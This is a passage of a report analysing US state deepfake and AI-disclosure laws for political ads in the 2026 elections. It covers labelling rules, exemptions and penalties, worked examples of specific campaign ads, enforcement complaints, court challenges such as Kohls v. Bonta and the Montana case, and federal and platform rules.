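Most deepfake laws also depend on the sponsor's intent. Michigan's applies only if the sponsor knows that the media is false, intends to harm a candidate and intends to change votes by making people believe that the fake event took place. The harm and the deception must both be reasonably likely. A sponsor could admit wanting to damage an opponent but deny wanting anyone to believe the scene was real. Maryland's law also covers recklessness, but it requires actual or intended harm to a voter or ballot petition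 and doesn't define that harm.

Michigan's deepfake statute applies only if a reasonable viewer would wrongly believe that the person did or said what the media shows. Maine has a similar test and a second one for alterations that give a reasonable person a "materially different understanding or impression" of a candidate. The second test could apply to a deepfake that shows a candidate delivering a real quotation, such as the one of Graham Platner reading his old Reddit posts. In Tennessee, the deepfake must be one that "realistically portrays" something that did not happen. R Street Institute's *Testimony In Opposition to TN House Bill 1513* objected that judges would have to decide in the middle of a campaign whether a deepfake met that test and whether the sponsor had used AI.

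Many of the laws apply only for a set period before an election. MultiState found that the most common period was 90 days, which for the November election began on 5 August. Colorado's law applies for 60 days before a primary and 90 days before a general election. Michigan's deepfake statute applies for 90 days before an election, but the state's labelling rule for paid ads applies all year.

### What a label had to look like

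| Rule | Required message | Size, place or length |
|---|---|---|
| Michigan, paid AI-generated ads | AI generated the ad "in whole or substantially" | In a video with sound: at least 4 seconds on screen, in letters as large as most other text, and at least 3 seconds spoken |
| Michigan, deepfakes | The media was "manipulated by technical means and depicts speech or conduct that did not occur", or similar | In a video: on screen throughout, in letters as large as most other text |
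| Maine | The ad contains material that has "been manipulated or altered" | Left to the state ethics commission |
| California, political committees' ads | "Ad generated or substantially altered using artificial intelligence" | – |
| Massachusetts bill, not law | The ad contains AI-generated material | At the beginning and end |

Michigan's deepfake label is the only one of these that states that the event did not happen. If the sponsor edited an existing recording, the ad must also direct viewers to the original. The Maine wording, which comes from the committee version of the bill, does not mention AI, so researchers who search for AI disclaimers could miss an ad that complied with the law. Colorado requires the file's metadata to identify the AI tool and record when it made the deepfake, which helps investigators more than viewers.

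Aric Nesbitt's June video of a tractor attack on Michigan Democrats combined the state's two labels. Bridge Michigan reported that, at the end, an AI-generated version of Attorney General Dana Nessel told viewers that Michigan law required her to disclose the AI and that the video showed "speech and conduct that did not occur". This was more than the law required, because the scene was an obvious fantasy. If a reasonable viewer could have taken it for real, the deepfake statute would have required more than a statement at the end.

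### Exemptions and penalties

Michigan's labelling rule and Maine's law both exempt satire and parody. Michigan's deepfake statute has no express exemption, but its reasonable-viewer test excludes anything obviously unreal. These exemptions help sponsors most when an ad combines a ridiculous scene with a serious accusation.

Some state laws also protect broadcasters. Michigan exempts stations paid to run an ad, and Tennessee added a similar exemption for stations and streaming services that did not create the deepfake, according to LegiList's *SB 1624* (2026). In Maine, a station or newspaper is liable only if it has "actual knowledge" that a paid ad contains manipulated media, and a complaint alone doesn't prove that it knew. A candidate who reports a deepfake to a station therefore can't rely on these laws to force it to pull the ad.

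In most states, the candidate in a deepfake can sue the sponsor, according to Wiley. California lets anyone sue to have a deepfake removed, whereas in Maryland only the state can enforce the law. Michigan allows suits by the attorney general, the person in the deepfake, an affected candidate or a group representing voters. They can seek a permanent injunction, which a court issues at the end of a case, but not a preliminary injunction, which it can issue while the case is pending. A case would therefore have to finish within weeks for the order to come before the vote.

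Michigan's fine for an unlabelled paid ad is at most $250 for a first violation and $1,000 for each later one. A sponsor that spends $80,000 on airtime could easily treat $250 as a business expense, although the total would rise if each broadcast counted as a separate violation. The Maine Legislature's *An Act Regarding Synthetic Media in Campaign Advertising* capped the fine at five times the amount spent on the ad, or $400,000 in this example. It also excluded these ads from a rule that lets the state ethics commission waive the penalty if a sponsor adds missing information within ten days.

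Other laws carry possible jail time. A first violation of Michigan's deepfake statute can lead to up to 90 days, and a repeat violation within five years of a conviction can lead to up to five years. The maximum is five years in Maryland and two in Louisiana.

### The states where the main ads ran

Most of the effective dates below come from WashU Law's *Political Media*, a table of state statutes. Public Citizen's tracker gives the history of the failed bills.

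| State | Law on political deepfakes or AI-generated ads | In force |
|---|---|---|
| Texas | Bans deceptive deepfake videos in the last 30 days | 1 September 2019 |
| Georgia | None | – |
| Massachusetts | None by early August 2026 | Earlier law expired in February 2025 |
| Virginia | No election law, but people can sue over their likeness | – |
| Ohio | None | – |
| Michigan | Requires labels on paid AI-generated ads; bans unlabelled deepfakes in the last 90 days | 2024 |
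| New York | Requires disclosure | 20 April 2024 |
| Maine | Requires disclosure | 29 July 2026 |
| Oregon | Requires disclosure | 27 March 2024 |
| Tennessee | Requires disclosure | 1 July 2026 |
| Minnesota | Bans deepfakes in the last 90 days, even with a label | Passed in 2023, amended in 2024 |
| California | Requires disclosure by political committees; courts blocked two stricter laws | 1 January 2025 |

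The Texas Election Code defines a deepfake as a video, made "with the intent to deceive", that appears to show a real person doing something that did not happen. The definition does not cover audio or still images. Violating the law is a Class A misdemeanor, punishable by up to a year in jail. HB 366, a bill to require disclosure, passed the state House in April 2025 but failed that June.

James Talarico had himself proposed removing the 30-day window, in *H.B. No. 2795*. The existing offence applies to a person who creates a deepfake and causes its publication, so a campaign that publishes a consultant's work could argue that it did not create the video. The bill would also have closed this gap by covering anyone who "creates or causes to be created" a deepfake and publishes it.

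The window for the November election opened on 4 October, almost four weeks after Ken Paxton released "King James". *AI campaign deepfakes are starting to draw legal threats* (Walker, 2026) reported that Vikki Goodwin, the Democratic candidate for lieutenant governor, argued that it should open 30 days before early voting. The statute refers only to "an election". Even on Goodwin's reading, the window would have opened in the second half of September, after Dan Patrick first posted his football ad.

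**Georgia, Virginia and Ohio.** In Georgia, both chambers passed versions of SB 9 in March 2025, but the bill failed in January 2026, two months after Mike Collins released his deepfake of Jon Ossoff. Virginia's legislature passed two deepfake bills in February 2025, but the governor vetoed them in March. Wiley thought a candidate shown in a deepfake in Virginia could sue much as a trademark owner could. That might have given Abigail Spanberger a claim over the Loudoun County ads, but some states exempt political campaigns from likeness laws, and Wiley does not say whether Virginia does. Ohio had two bills pending in June 2026 and no law when the school board candidates posted their video.

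New York law required a clear disclosure in political communications that used AI, according to *Democrats file complaint over Blakeman's AI-generated campaign ads* (Hughes, 2026). Bruce Blakeman's imitation drug commercial should therefore have had one unless an exemption applied. Public Citizen's New York list has seven more entries for deepfake bills, all of which failed that June.

**Maine.** Lawmakers passed a labeling bill in March, but LobbyComply Blog's *Maine Legislature Adjourns Sine Die* (2026) gives 29 July as the general effective date for non-emergency laws. The deepfake of Platner and the ad with the fake Barack Obama were both released before that date, so the new law didn't require labels on them when they first appeared.

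Oregon requires a disclaimer on campaign communications made with synthetic media, and violators face civil penalties. In October, a complaint about an allegedly AI-altered photo in a Multnomah County campaign became another possible test of the law, according to OPB's *Did a Multnomah County opposition campaign violate state AI disclosure law?* (2026).

**Tennessee.** Two Republicans running for Congress, Johnny Garrett and Van Hilleary, released unlabelled AI-generated ads about each other in the summer. Hilleary's showed a fake Garrett shaking hands with drag queens and laughing with Nancy Pelosi. Garrett's showed Hilleary's campaign bus driving into a swamp. Garrett, a state representative, had voted for Tennessee's disclosure law, NewsChannel 5 reported in *AI political ads draw scrutiny in the Tennessee 6th Congressional District race*.

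Garrett has the better legal argument because the law applies to fakes of a candidate, and his ad shows Hilleary's face only in a design on the bus. Both campaigns also argued that the law did not cover federal races. To test that, a voter would have to complain to a district attorney, or one of the candidates would have to sue, according to WPLN News' *Tennessee banned AI in political ads. Why candidates are using it anyway* (2026). According to BillTrack50's summary, *TN HB1513* (2026), the original bill made a violation a Class C misdemeanor and let candidates seek damages.

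### Minnesota and California

Minnesota bans deepfakes intended to harm a candidate if the person shown has not consented, even if they carry a disclaimer. According to the Montana Legislature's *Statutes Governing the Use of AI in Elections and Campaigns* (2024), a first offence could bring 90 days in jail and a $1,000 fine, and a second within five years could bring five years and $10,000. People could also ask a court to stop publication. A law like this would have been a much bigger obstacle to the NRSC than a rule about the font size of disclaimers.

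California's legislature banned certain deceptive election media and required platforms to block some deepfakes, but courts stopped both measures. The state still requires political committees to label ads that are AI-generated or substantially altered. FiftyPlusOne noted that Spencer Pratt's unlabelled videos needed no disclosure if they were not meant to harm a candidate or deceive voters. Since the videos showed Karen Bass as the Joker, it would not be hard to argue that they were meant to harm her candidacy. Lawmakers were considering further rules in August, according to The Mercury News' *AI-generated content is flooding political campaigns* (2026).

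### Whether state laws bind federal candidates

Many of the best-known AI-generated ads were about US House or Senate races. Louisiana's law expressly excludes candidates for federal office, while Tennessee's does not address them.

Michigan's labelling rule expressly includes federal office, as its supporters intended. But the Michigan Department of State told Bridge Michigan in July that it was not applying the rule to federal candidates, because the campaign finance act excludes them from its definition of "candidate". It was still considering whether the rule covered other groups' spending on federal races. One weakness in the department's argument is that the rule also covers ads about "any election to federal, state, or local office", a phrase that does not depend on the definition of a candidate. The argument is even weaker for Michigan's deepfake statute, which is in a different act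 and includes federal elections in its own definition.

The Federal Election Campaign Act, the main federal law on campaign money, could preempt, or override, state rules for federal campaigns. Elias Law Group saw "material questions" about this in Michigan. A sponsor in a Senate race could therefore have a defence even if its ad clearly broke the state's law.

### Example 1: the NRSC's Talarico ad in Texas

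The Texas offence has several elements, and a prosecutor would have to prove all of them.

| Element | The March 2026 ad | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| A video of a real person | An 85-second video of a fake Talarico | Yes |
| An action that did not occur | Talarico did not perform the reading or make the added remarks | Yes |
| Intent to injure a candidate or influence an election | It attacked the Democratic nominee | Almost certainly |
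| Intent to deceive | It had a faint AI label and called itself a "dramatic reading", but included invented remarks | Disputed |
| The same person created it and caused its publication | The NRSC published it, but may have hired someone to make it | Unclear |
| Publication within 30 days of an election | It came out 76 days before the runoff and 237 days before the general election | No |

The timing alone makes the ad lawful on the usual reading of the statute. Had the ad run in October, the NRSC's defence that it used Talarico's real words would not have helped much, because the statute concerns fake actions and he never performed the reading. The main question would have been whether the NRSC intended to deceive. The label would have been evidence for the NRSC, but Texas law does not make a label an automatic defence.

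Dale's *Republicans release AI deepfake of James Talarico* described the law as applying in the month before an election. The statute's wording is "within 30 days of an election", which could literally include the days after one, and the NRSC released the ad eight days after the March primary. A court would probably reject that reading because nobody can influence a vote that has already taken place, but the offence also covers intent to injure a candidate, which someone could still have after the vote.

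It is also uncertain whether leaving an old video online after 4 October counts as distributing it within the window. Reposting it would be riskier. Fox 26 Houston reported that the ban covers only state races. The section itself has no such limit, so one would have to come from another part of Texas law or from federal law.

### Example 2: Brian Shortsleeve's radio ad in Massachusetts

Shortsleeve posted an ad with a cloned voice of Maura Healey on 20 January 2026. Massachusetts had passed a deepfake law in November 2024, but it expired three months later and the state had not replaced it, so state election law did not require him to include an AI disclaimer. Federal election law did not apply either, because the race was for governor.

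Three weeks later, the state House passed two bills, which Speaker Ron Mariano announced in *House Passes Bills Regulating AI Use in Elections* (2026). The disclosure bill passed 157 to 0, the Daily Hampshire Gazette reported. It would have covered AI-generated audio intended to influence a vote, with a fine of up to $1,000. Shortsleeve's ad fits that description and had no disclosure at the beginning or end. Its caption, which presented it as a parody, would not have met the bill's disclosure requirement.

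One representative proposed an amendment on "disclosure loopholes on internet advertisements" and then withdrew it, according to the Massachusetts Legislature's *An Act enhancing disclosure requirements for synthetic media in political advertising*. Such a loophole might have mattered for Shortsleeve's ad, which was an Instagram post. Shortsleeve could also have claimed that the ad was satire, a defence that many state laws allow.

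The second bill would have banned deceptive communications about candidates in the 90 days before an election. It would not have covered Shortsleeve's ad, which came out more than nine months before the general election. Neither bill was in force in time for the summer campaign. According to the Massachusetts Legislature, the disclosure bill was still with the Senate Committee on Ways and Means on 6 August.

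### Example 3: the Front Line Action ad in Michigan

Front Line Action's ad attacking Abdul El-Sayed showed him playing a board game with a "Celebrate 9/11" card and included a fake family photograph. If the group's federal filing refers to this ad, the ad first ran on 12 September, 52 days before the election.

Under Michigan's labelling rule, this was a paid ad with AI-generated images about an election to federal office. The rule covers any "person, committee, or other entity", so a super PAC would have to comply if the rule applied to federal races. The Department of State had left that question open in July.

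The ad had the written and spoken disclaimers that the rule requires, although the reports do not give their size or length. Front Line Action disclosed that AI had created the ad "in whole or in part", while the statute uses "in whole or substantially". A regulator would probably accept this slight difference. The group could also have relied on the exemption for satire.

The deepfake statute is harder to apply. No reasonable viewer would think the board game was real, but someone could mistake the photograph of El-Sayed with Hasan Piker and four women in face veils for a real one. The group knew the photograph was fake, published it inside the 90-day window and clearly wanted to hurt El-Sayed's chances. A plaintiff would still have to show that the group intended to change votes by making people believe the photograph was real, and that it was reasonably likely to succeed.

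If the photograph met those tests, the AI disclaimer might not protect the group. This statute requires a notice throughout the video that the scene did not occur, but the group disclosed only its use of AI. If the law applied, El-Sayed, Piker and El-Sayed's half-sister Eman Abdelhadi, who appears at the board game, could each have sued. None could have asked for a preliminary injunction, so the ad could have stayed on the air until the court's final decision.

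## Enforcement, court challenges and federal rules

State laws did little to punish unlabelled ads during the 2026 campaign. On 25 September Goldin reported for the Associated Press that sponsors were still leaving out AI disclaimers despite these laws. By then people in New York, Oregon and Michigan had filed complaints about AI-generated ads, but none is known to have led to a fine. The autumn's best-documented court order, in Montana, protected a sponsor from the state's law.

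### Complaints in New York and Oregon

In August the chair of New York's Democratic Party, Jay Jacobs, asked the state Board of Elections to act against Bruce Blakeman's unlabelled ads, according to City & State's *State Democratic Party files formal complaint over Blakeman’s AI use* (2026). He also objected that Blakeman was paying for them partly with public matching funds, which New York adds to small donations to candidates. Losing those funds would probably hurt a campaign more than a modest fine. The board declined to comment to Newsday, and the state's election enforcement division did not say whether it had investigated any violation of the 2024 disclosure law.

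The law applies to "materially deceptive" media and exempts satire, which is how Blakeman described his videos. Newsday found a disclosure at the end of many of his AI-generated ads but none on a 13 June video that showed him and Kathy Hochul as basketball players. The disclosures would make it hard for his campaign to claim that it didn't know about the rule, but it can still argue that the rule never applied to his videos. No decision on the complaint has been reported.

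Oregon went further and opened a formal investigation. The Secretary of State's office began it after Mary Doyle, then a Democratic candidate in a neighbouring congressional district, complained on 15 May about Jonathan Lockwood's unlabelled videos. The law had been in force since 2024, but VanderHart reports that nobody had tested it before this year. If investigators decide that Lockwood broke it, they can take him to court, where a judge could fine him up to $10,000. The case was still open in July, and no outcome has been reported since.

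Oregon's definition covers a depiction that a reasonable person would believe shows "a real individual" doing something that did not occur. This favours Lockwood on his best-known videos, since few people would believe that footage of the governor with glowing red eyes is real. The state has a stronger case against his post of rioters attacking Trump supporters in Portland, but he could argue that the law protects only real people and that the rioters did not depict anyone in particular.

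Oregon had a second investigation open in July, into whether a candidate for the Deschutes County Commission had used AI-generated images of herself without disclosing it. The case involved no impersonation of anyone against their will, which shows that disclosure laws can cover more than the deepfakes of opponents that lawmakers usually cite when passing them.

### One lawsuit in Michigan

By the summer, Michigan's law had been used in court only once, by a state Senate candidate who sued over how he was portrayed, according to Jackson. The candidate was almost certainly Jason Tunney, a Republican who ran in a special election for the 35th District. He sought $150,000 in damages from a right-wing media personality over deepfake videos, MLive reported in *State Senate candidate Jason Tunney seeks $150000 in damages in deepfake lawsuit*. No ruling has been reported.

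Tunney called the videos an "unlawful and deceptive attempt" to influence the special primary on 3 February. He told Michigan News Source that the state police were investigating, while the attorney general's office said it had no investigation of its own. The defendant does not appear to be a rival campaign, a party committee or a super PAC, so even this case did not test the law against the usual sponsors of AI-generated ads.

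The complaint about Bridget Brink's picture, filed in June, concerned a super PAC ad. According to States Newsroom, the ad used footage from Brink's 2019 confirmation hearing and the disputed shot of Donald Trump holding a folder. Detection tools found no strong signs of AI, and as of July the state had not decided whether its labelling rule covered groups that spend money on federal races.

A law can have an effect even if it leads to few court cases. In June, Aric Nesbitt's campaign released three entirely AI-generated ads against Jocelyn Benson, all with the disclaimers Michigan requires, Bridge Michigan reported. One shows the Statue of Liberty seeming to crush Zohran Mamdani and Abdul El-Sayed. Nesbitt could probably have relied on the exemption for satire, so he may have labelled the ads to avoid an argument. If other campaigns did the same, the law changed more ads than the number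 of lawsuits suggests.

### Montana's mailers

The Montana case began when a political committee called Accountability in State Government sent out hundreds of mailers with AI-altered photographs of state lawmakers before the Republican legislative primaries. Some lawmakers appeared to hold pride flags and wear pronoun badges. The images represented bills the lawmakers had supported, according to *Accountability in State Government and Dan Bartel v. Austin Knudsen*, a case page by the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute, the law firm that represents the committee. The committee criticized support for a higher fuel tax with another mailer, which showed a candidate pumping ten-dollar bills from a petrol pump.

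Three candidates complained that the mailers broke Montana's 2025 deepfake law, and the state's Commissioner of Political Practices wrote to the committee to say he was investigating. The committee and its treasurer, Dan Bartel, a former Republican legislator, sued on 6 May. Their lawyer, Matthew Monforton, called Montana's legislators "the biggest crybabies in the nation" (Drew, *Digitally altered political mailers spur lawsuit over Montana AI law*). The commissioner later said he would dismiss the complaints, but the judge decided the committee still had reason to fear prosecution over its next ads.

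At a hearing in August, Bartel's lawyers argued that the pictures were not deepfakes, according to KTVQ's *Montana law restricting AI-generated political content heard in federal court*. The argument is weaker than it sounds, because a real photograph of a legislator with a flag added still shows something that never happened, and it is more believable than a wholly invented scene.

On 16 September Judge Susan Watters ruled for the committee on free-speech grounds. She found that the law restricted speech because of its content and viewpoint, so it had to pass strict scrutiny. Under that test, a state needs a compelling reason for a restriction and must limit no more speech than necessary. AI Challenge Watch's *Accountability in State Government v. Knudsen* explains that Watters accepted protecting elections as a compelling reason but thought the law was too broad. The viewpoint finding makes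 sense because the law required disclaimers on negative AI-generated ads, as MediaPost notes, but not on flattering ones.

The ruling was a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that lasts while the case continues. Lutey (2026) reported in *Federal court blocks Montana's AI campaign ad law* that it lets the committee run the ads it had planned for the general election. The injunction protects only the committee and Bartel, so Montana could still enforce the law against everyone else, although any other sponsor could now cite Watters's reasoning.

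### Where the main court cases stand

| Case | Law | Latest known ruling | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohls v. Bonta | California AB 2655, which required platforms to remove some deepfakes | Struck down, 5 August 2025 | California has appealed |
| Kohls v. Bonta | California AB 2839, which banned deceptive election media | Struck down, 29 August 2025 | California has appealed |
| Kohls v. Ellison | Minnesota's ban on election deepfakes | Appeals court refused to block it, 9 February 2026 | Law in force; plaintiffs asked for a rehearing in March |
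| X Corp. v. Ellison | The same Minnesota ban | One of X's claims rejected, 2 December 2025 | Law in force; free-speech claim undecided |
| The Babylon Bee's case in Hawaii | Act 191, which banned deceptive election media | Struck down, January 2026 | State can't enforce it |
| Accountability in State Government v. Knudsen | Montana's 2025 deepfake law | Preliminary injunction, 16 September 2026 | Law blocked for the plaintiffs only |

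The Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute, a conservative-leaning public interest firm, brought the Montana case and both of the Kohls cases. Most of the plaintiffs in the older cases are satirists or websites. The Montana committee is the only plaintiff that makes ordinary attack ads, so its case is the best indication of how courts might treat the super PACs and campaigns of 2026.

### Kohls v. Bonta in California

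Christopher Kohls makes political videos under the name "Mr Reagan". In July 2024 he posted a parody of a Kamala Harris campaign ad, in which an AI-generated copy of her voice calls her "the ultimate diversity hire". Governor Gavin Newsom denounced it, and on 17 September he signed two laws against election deepfakes. Kohls sued within minutes, according to Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Kohls v. Bonta* (2024). X, the video site Rumble and the satirical website The Babylon Bee later joined the challenge.

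California's AB 2655 would have made large platforms take down candidate deepfakes that users reported close to an election. Judge John Mendez struck it down on 5 August 2025, as Bloomberg Law's *Musk-Challenged California Anti-Deepfake Law Struck by Judge* (2025) reported. He based the ruling on Section 230, a federal law that generally shields websites from liability for what their users post. That reasoning doesn't help the people who make or sponsor the ads, because Section 230 doesn't protect them.

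AB 2839 targeted people who publish deceptive media, and Mendez's (2025) ruling on it in *Kohls v. Bonta* matters more for campaign ads. California argued that the law protected elections and let satirists publish if they added a label. Mendez agreed that election integrity was a compelling interest but found that the state had resorted to censorship when fact-checking and counter-speech (replies from the other side) would restrict speech less. He thought that compulsory labels would "kill the joke". He also found the law too vague, since the state could not say whether it covered Kohls's own video, and objected that it let people sue even if they had not been harmed.

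Mendez wrote that deepfakes "arguably pose significant risks to electoral integrity", in a passage quoted by The Washington Times (2025), but he did not think censorship could solve the problem. California appealed in September 2025, and both sides had filed their main briefs with the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, by March 2026. Two free-speech groups backed the plaintiffs that month in the *Brief of Amici Curiae Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression and TechFreedom* (2026). No decision has been reported.

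The rulings left California's labelling rule for political committees in place. The Los Angeles Times' *Judge blocks California law that targeted deepfake campaign ads* (2024) distinguished that rule from AB 2839 when Mendez first blocked the law. A super PAC therefore still had to label its AI-generated ads in California races in 2026, even though someone like Kohls did not.

### The free-speech argument and the reply to it

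Opponents of these laws say that the First Amendment protects political speech most strongly, and that officials should not decide which political claims are too false to publish. Officials could also abuse the laws, since those enforcing them may belong to the same party as the candidate in the deepfake. Newsom publicly condemned Kohls's video before signing a law against such videos.

Supporters of such laws reply that a deepfake misleads voters about what a person said, which is a narrower matter than whether a political claim is true. The Campaign Legal Center (2025), which supports campaign finance rules, argued in its brief for California that voters' interest in information justifies both banning fraudulent AI-generated ads and requiring labels on the others. The Electronic Privacy Information Center also defended California's AB 2839 (Cyberlaw Clinic, *Clinic Represents EPIC in Election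 Deepfake Case*, 2025). Courts already let governments require a "paid for by" line on political ads, and the Supreme Court upheld such disclaimers in *Citizens United* in 2010.

A label that says "AI-generated" is not much more of a burden than one that names the sponsor, so the comparison seems a good one for ordinary attack ads. It is weaker for satire, because explaining a parody makes it less funny. A label would not spoil the Mike Collins ad in that way by disclosing that Jon Ossoff never said he had only seen a farm on Instagram. Counter-speech, Mendez's preferred remedy, helps only if the people who saw the deepfake also see the correction, and the sponsor of a television ad can pay to show the fake far more often than a newspaper can publish a fact-check.

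A narrower law than California's might survive a court challenge. Wiley's *AI Restrictions in Political Ads* attributes the defeats in California and Hawaii to the lack of an exemption for satire. Adding one would probably help, but would not have resolved Mendez's objections about vagueness and who could sue. In Hawaii, Judge Shanlyn Park likewise found that Act 191 discriminated by content and by speaker, according to The Washington Times (2026). The law covered media that merely created a "risk" of harming a candidate's reputation, which an honest attack ad also does.

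### Kohls v. Ellison and X Corp. v. Ellison in Minnesota

Minnesota's law has survived so far, even though it is stricter than California's in that labeling a deepfake does not make it legal. Kohls sued in September 2024 together with Mary Franson, a Republican state representative who had voted for the law and later reposted his Harris video.

In January 2025 a federal judge refused to block Minnesota's election deepfake law. She ruled that it did not apply to content that nobody would believe, such as parody, so Kohls had not shown that it threatened him (States United's *Kohls v. Ellison*). The Eighth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Minnesota, agreed in February 2026. The challenge could still continue, according to the Volokh Conspiracy's *No Preliminary Injunction in Challenge to Minnesota Election Deepfake Law* (2026). Franson lost because she waited 16 months after the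 law passed to ask for an injunction, which the court thought undercut her claim of urgency, according to Bloomberg Law's *Minnesota Political Deepfake Ban to Stay in Place During Lawsuit* (2026).

Neither court decided whether the law violates the First Amendment. Minnesota can enforce it because the two plaintiffs either lacked standing or asked too late to block it.

Their petition for a rehearing makes a good point about what counts as parody. The appeals court relied on the word "parody" in the title of Kohls's post, but the title does not appear in the video. The Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute (2026) argues in the petition that the law's test is how realistic the video is, with no exception for accompanying text. The same question would arise with Brian Shortsleeve's fake Maura Healey recording, since only the Instagram caption presented it as a joke. If a caption is enough, a sponsor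 could post a realistic deepfake with "parody" in the title and leave other people to share the clip without the title. The Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Kohls v. Ellison* page lists no ruling on the petition.

X sued Minnesota separately in 2025, arguing that the law violated the First and Fourteenth Amendments and conflicted with Section 230. The judge put the constitutional claims on hold until the Eighth Circuit ruled in Kohls's case but let the Section 230 claim proceed, according to internetcases' *Court gives X opportunity to raise Section 230 claim in deepfake case* (2025).

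X's Section 230 challenge to Minnesota's deepfake law failed in December. The law punishes people who spread a deepfake with the intent to hurt a candidate or influence an election, and Judge Laura Provinzino found no evidence that X had done so. MediaPost's *Judge Narrows Musk's Challenge To Minnesota Deep Fake Law* quotes her as writing that X's lawyer "admitted as much". X had won on Section 230 in California because AB 2655 imposed duties on platforms regardless of their intent. FindLaw reports that the Fourteenth Amendment claim is also out of the case, which leaves the free-speech claim.

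No prosecution under the Minnesota law over a 2026 ad has been reported. The ban applies within 90 days of a party's nominating convention and during the voting period before an election, according to FindLaw. The NRSC's deepfake of James Talarico would have been a good test of the law if it had targeted a Minnesota candidate in one of those periods, because its label would not have exempted it from the ban and few people would find it unconvincing.

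### The Federal Election Commission

In 2023, Public Citizen asked the Federal Election Commission (FEC), which enforces campaign finance law, to write a rule on deepfakes. The commission declined in September 2024 and instead issued an interpretation that the existing ban on "fraudulent misrepresentation" applies whatever technology a campaign uses.

This ban only forbids a federal candidate, or someone working for one, from pretending to speak for another candidate or party in a damaging way. It was written to stop tricks such as forging a letter on an opponent's stationery. Ken Paxton appears in "King James" to approve the message, so his campaign could argue that it never pretended the ad came from Talarico. The rule about damaging an opponent also does not cover independent super PACs, which paid for many of the harshest ads.

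The FEC lost its quorum in the spring of 2025, and it needs at least four members to make rules or punish violations. Wiley found no federal regulation of these ads in June 2026, and in late October Dale Leal described their use of AI as still unregulated at the federal level. The FEC's 2024 interpretation was therefore its most recent known statement on the subject before the midterms.

### The Federal Communications Commission and broadcasters

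In July 2024, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) proposed a rule that would have required television and radio stations and cable and satellite providers to ask whether a political ad contained AI-generated content. If it did, they would have had to say so on the air and in their public files. The proposal did not cover streaming services or social media, where many of the 2026 ads appeared. Brendan Carr, one of the commissioners who voted against it, became chairman in January 2025, and the FCC had not adopted the rule by the midterms.

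The FCC's proposed rule would still have helped researchers, because a station's file would have recorded what the sponsor said about AI. Sponsors could have lied, but giving a false written answer is riskier for them than leaving a label off an ad.

Stations also have limited power to refuse a deepfake. Under section 315 of the Communications Act, a broadcaster that runs a candidate's ad may not censor it. Because of that ban, the Supreme Court ruled in 1959 that people can't sue the station for defamation over what the candidate says. If Paxton had bought time for "King James" on a Texas station, the station could not have cut out the fake Talarico.

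The protection covers ads by candidates in which they appear or speak, but not ads by outside groups. Senate Leadership Fund sponsored the ads about Ossoff's beauty treatments, so stations were free to drop them when he demanded it. Stations could also be sued if they kept running the ads. A candidate therefore has a better chance of getting a deepfake off television if a super PAC sponsored it than if an opponent did.

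### Bills in Congress and federal action against state laws

Two Senate bills came closest to regulating AI-generated campaign ads. One would have banned deceptive AI-generated depictions of federal candidates, and the other would have required disclaimers on AI-generated political ads. Both had some Republican support in the Senate, and the Senate Rules Committee approved them in May 2024, but neither got a floor vote. The ban's sponsors reintroduced it in 2025.

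A newer bill, the Fraudulent Artificial Intelligence Regulations (FAIR) Elections Act, would do less about campaign ads. It would ban false AI-generated content meant to stop people from voting, such as a fake notice about polling dates. Most of its other provisions concern removing people from voter rolls, according to the *Summary of The Fraudulent Artificial Intelligence Regulations (FAIR) Elections Act of 2026* (2026) from Senator Merkley's office. None of the provisions in the summary would have stopped the deepfakes of Talarico or Ossoff.

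The bill would also ban deepfakes of election officials. In Michigan, Jocelyn Benson was running for governor while she was secretary of state, the office that oversees the state's elections. A ban might have protected her, but not her opponents, from deepfakes, unless the bill's full text makes an exception for officials who are candidates.

Axios reported in June that Democrats wanted to require disclosure if they won control of Congress. Any bill that hasn't passed when the current Congress ends in January 2027 must be reintroduced.

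The federal government has also tried to limit state AI laws in general. The House of Representatives voted in May 2025 to halt their enforcement for ten years, but the Senate removed the measure by 99 to 1. That December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, though the order can't repeal a state law by itself. Private plaintiffs brought the cases in California, Minnesota and Hawaii, and AI Challenge Watch, which tracks both the task force and private lawsuits, lists the Montana case as a private challenge too.

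### What the platforms required

Most large platforms had their own rules on AI in political ads, according to Wiley. The rules applied nationwide, so they could cover an ad in Georgia or Ohio that no state law did.

Since January 2024, Meta has required political advertisers to disclose when an ad uses AI or other digital tools to show a real person saying or doing something they did not. The rule also covers realistic people who do not exist and realistic events that never happened. Meta adds a notice to the ad once the advertiser discloses this. Google has required election advertisers to disclose realistic synthetic people and events since November 2023. For some types of ad, Google generates the label after the advertiser ticks a box, and for others the advertiser has to provide it.

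As written, these rules go further than many state laws. Most deepfake laws would not apply to the crowd in Jasmine Crockett's ad, because it impersonates no specific person. Both companies' rules, however, seem to cover a realistic crowd that never gathered, if she paid to promote the ad. Both companies exempt trivial edits, and neither rule is aimed at obvious cartoons.

The rules depend heavily on what advertisers disclose, and they apply to paid ads. Lockwood and the Ohio school board candidates published their videos as ordinary Facebook posts. Meta labels such posts through a separate system that relies partly on signals embedded in the file. YouTube's label can also appear on ordinary uploads, as it did on Crockett's baby video and the NRSC's deepfake of Chuck Schumer. Coverage of Citizens for Sanity's ads about Talarico does not show whether Meta put a notice on them.

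TikTok banned paid political advertising in 2019, and there is no sign it had lifted the ban by the midterms. A campaign could still post an AI-generated video there, but TikTok required users to label realistic AI-generated content.

X resumed selling political ads in 2023. It has a general policy against deceptive synthetic media, but the NRSC posted its deepfakes of Schumer and Talarico there. There is no report that X removed either one, though a community note identified the Talarico video as a deepfake.

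## Evidence on how the ads affect voters

Most states and platforms with rules on AI-generated ads relied on labels, which help only if viewers notice them and then discount the ad. Researchers have tested whether viewers do either, and how deepfakes affect the reputations of the people they show and the people who publish them. Most of these experiments used fictional politicians or videos made before 2026, and no published experiment seems to have used an ad from the midterms.

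### Telling real from fake

In the March article that The Express Tribune republished, Reuters wrote that the ads "appear to be effective" and cited a 2025 study from the *Journal of Creative Communications*. That study, Momeni's *Artificial Intelligence and Political Deepfakes*, analyzed viewers' comments on a single Instagram deepfake of Hillary Clinton. Momeni concluded that people struggle to recognize deepfakes and that the videos affect their opinions. Comments can show that a video fooled some people, but most viewers never comment, and comments alone can't show what the commenters thought before they watched.

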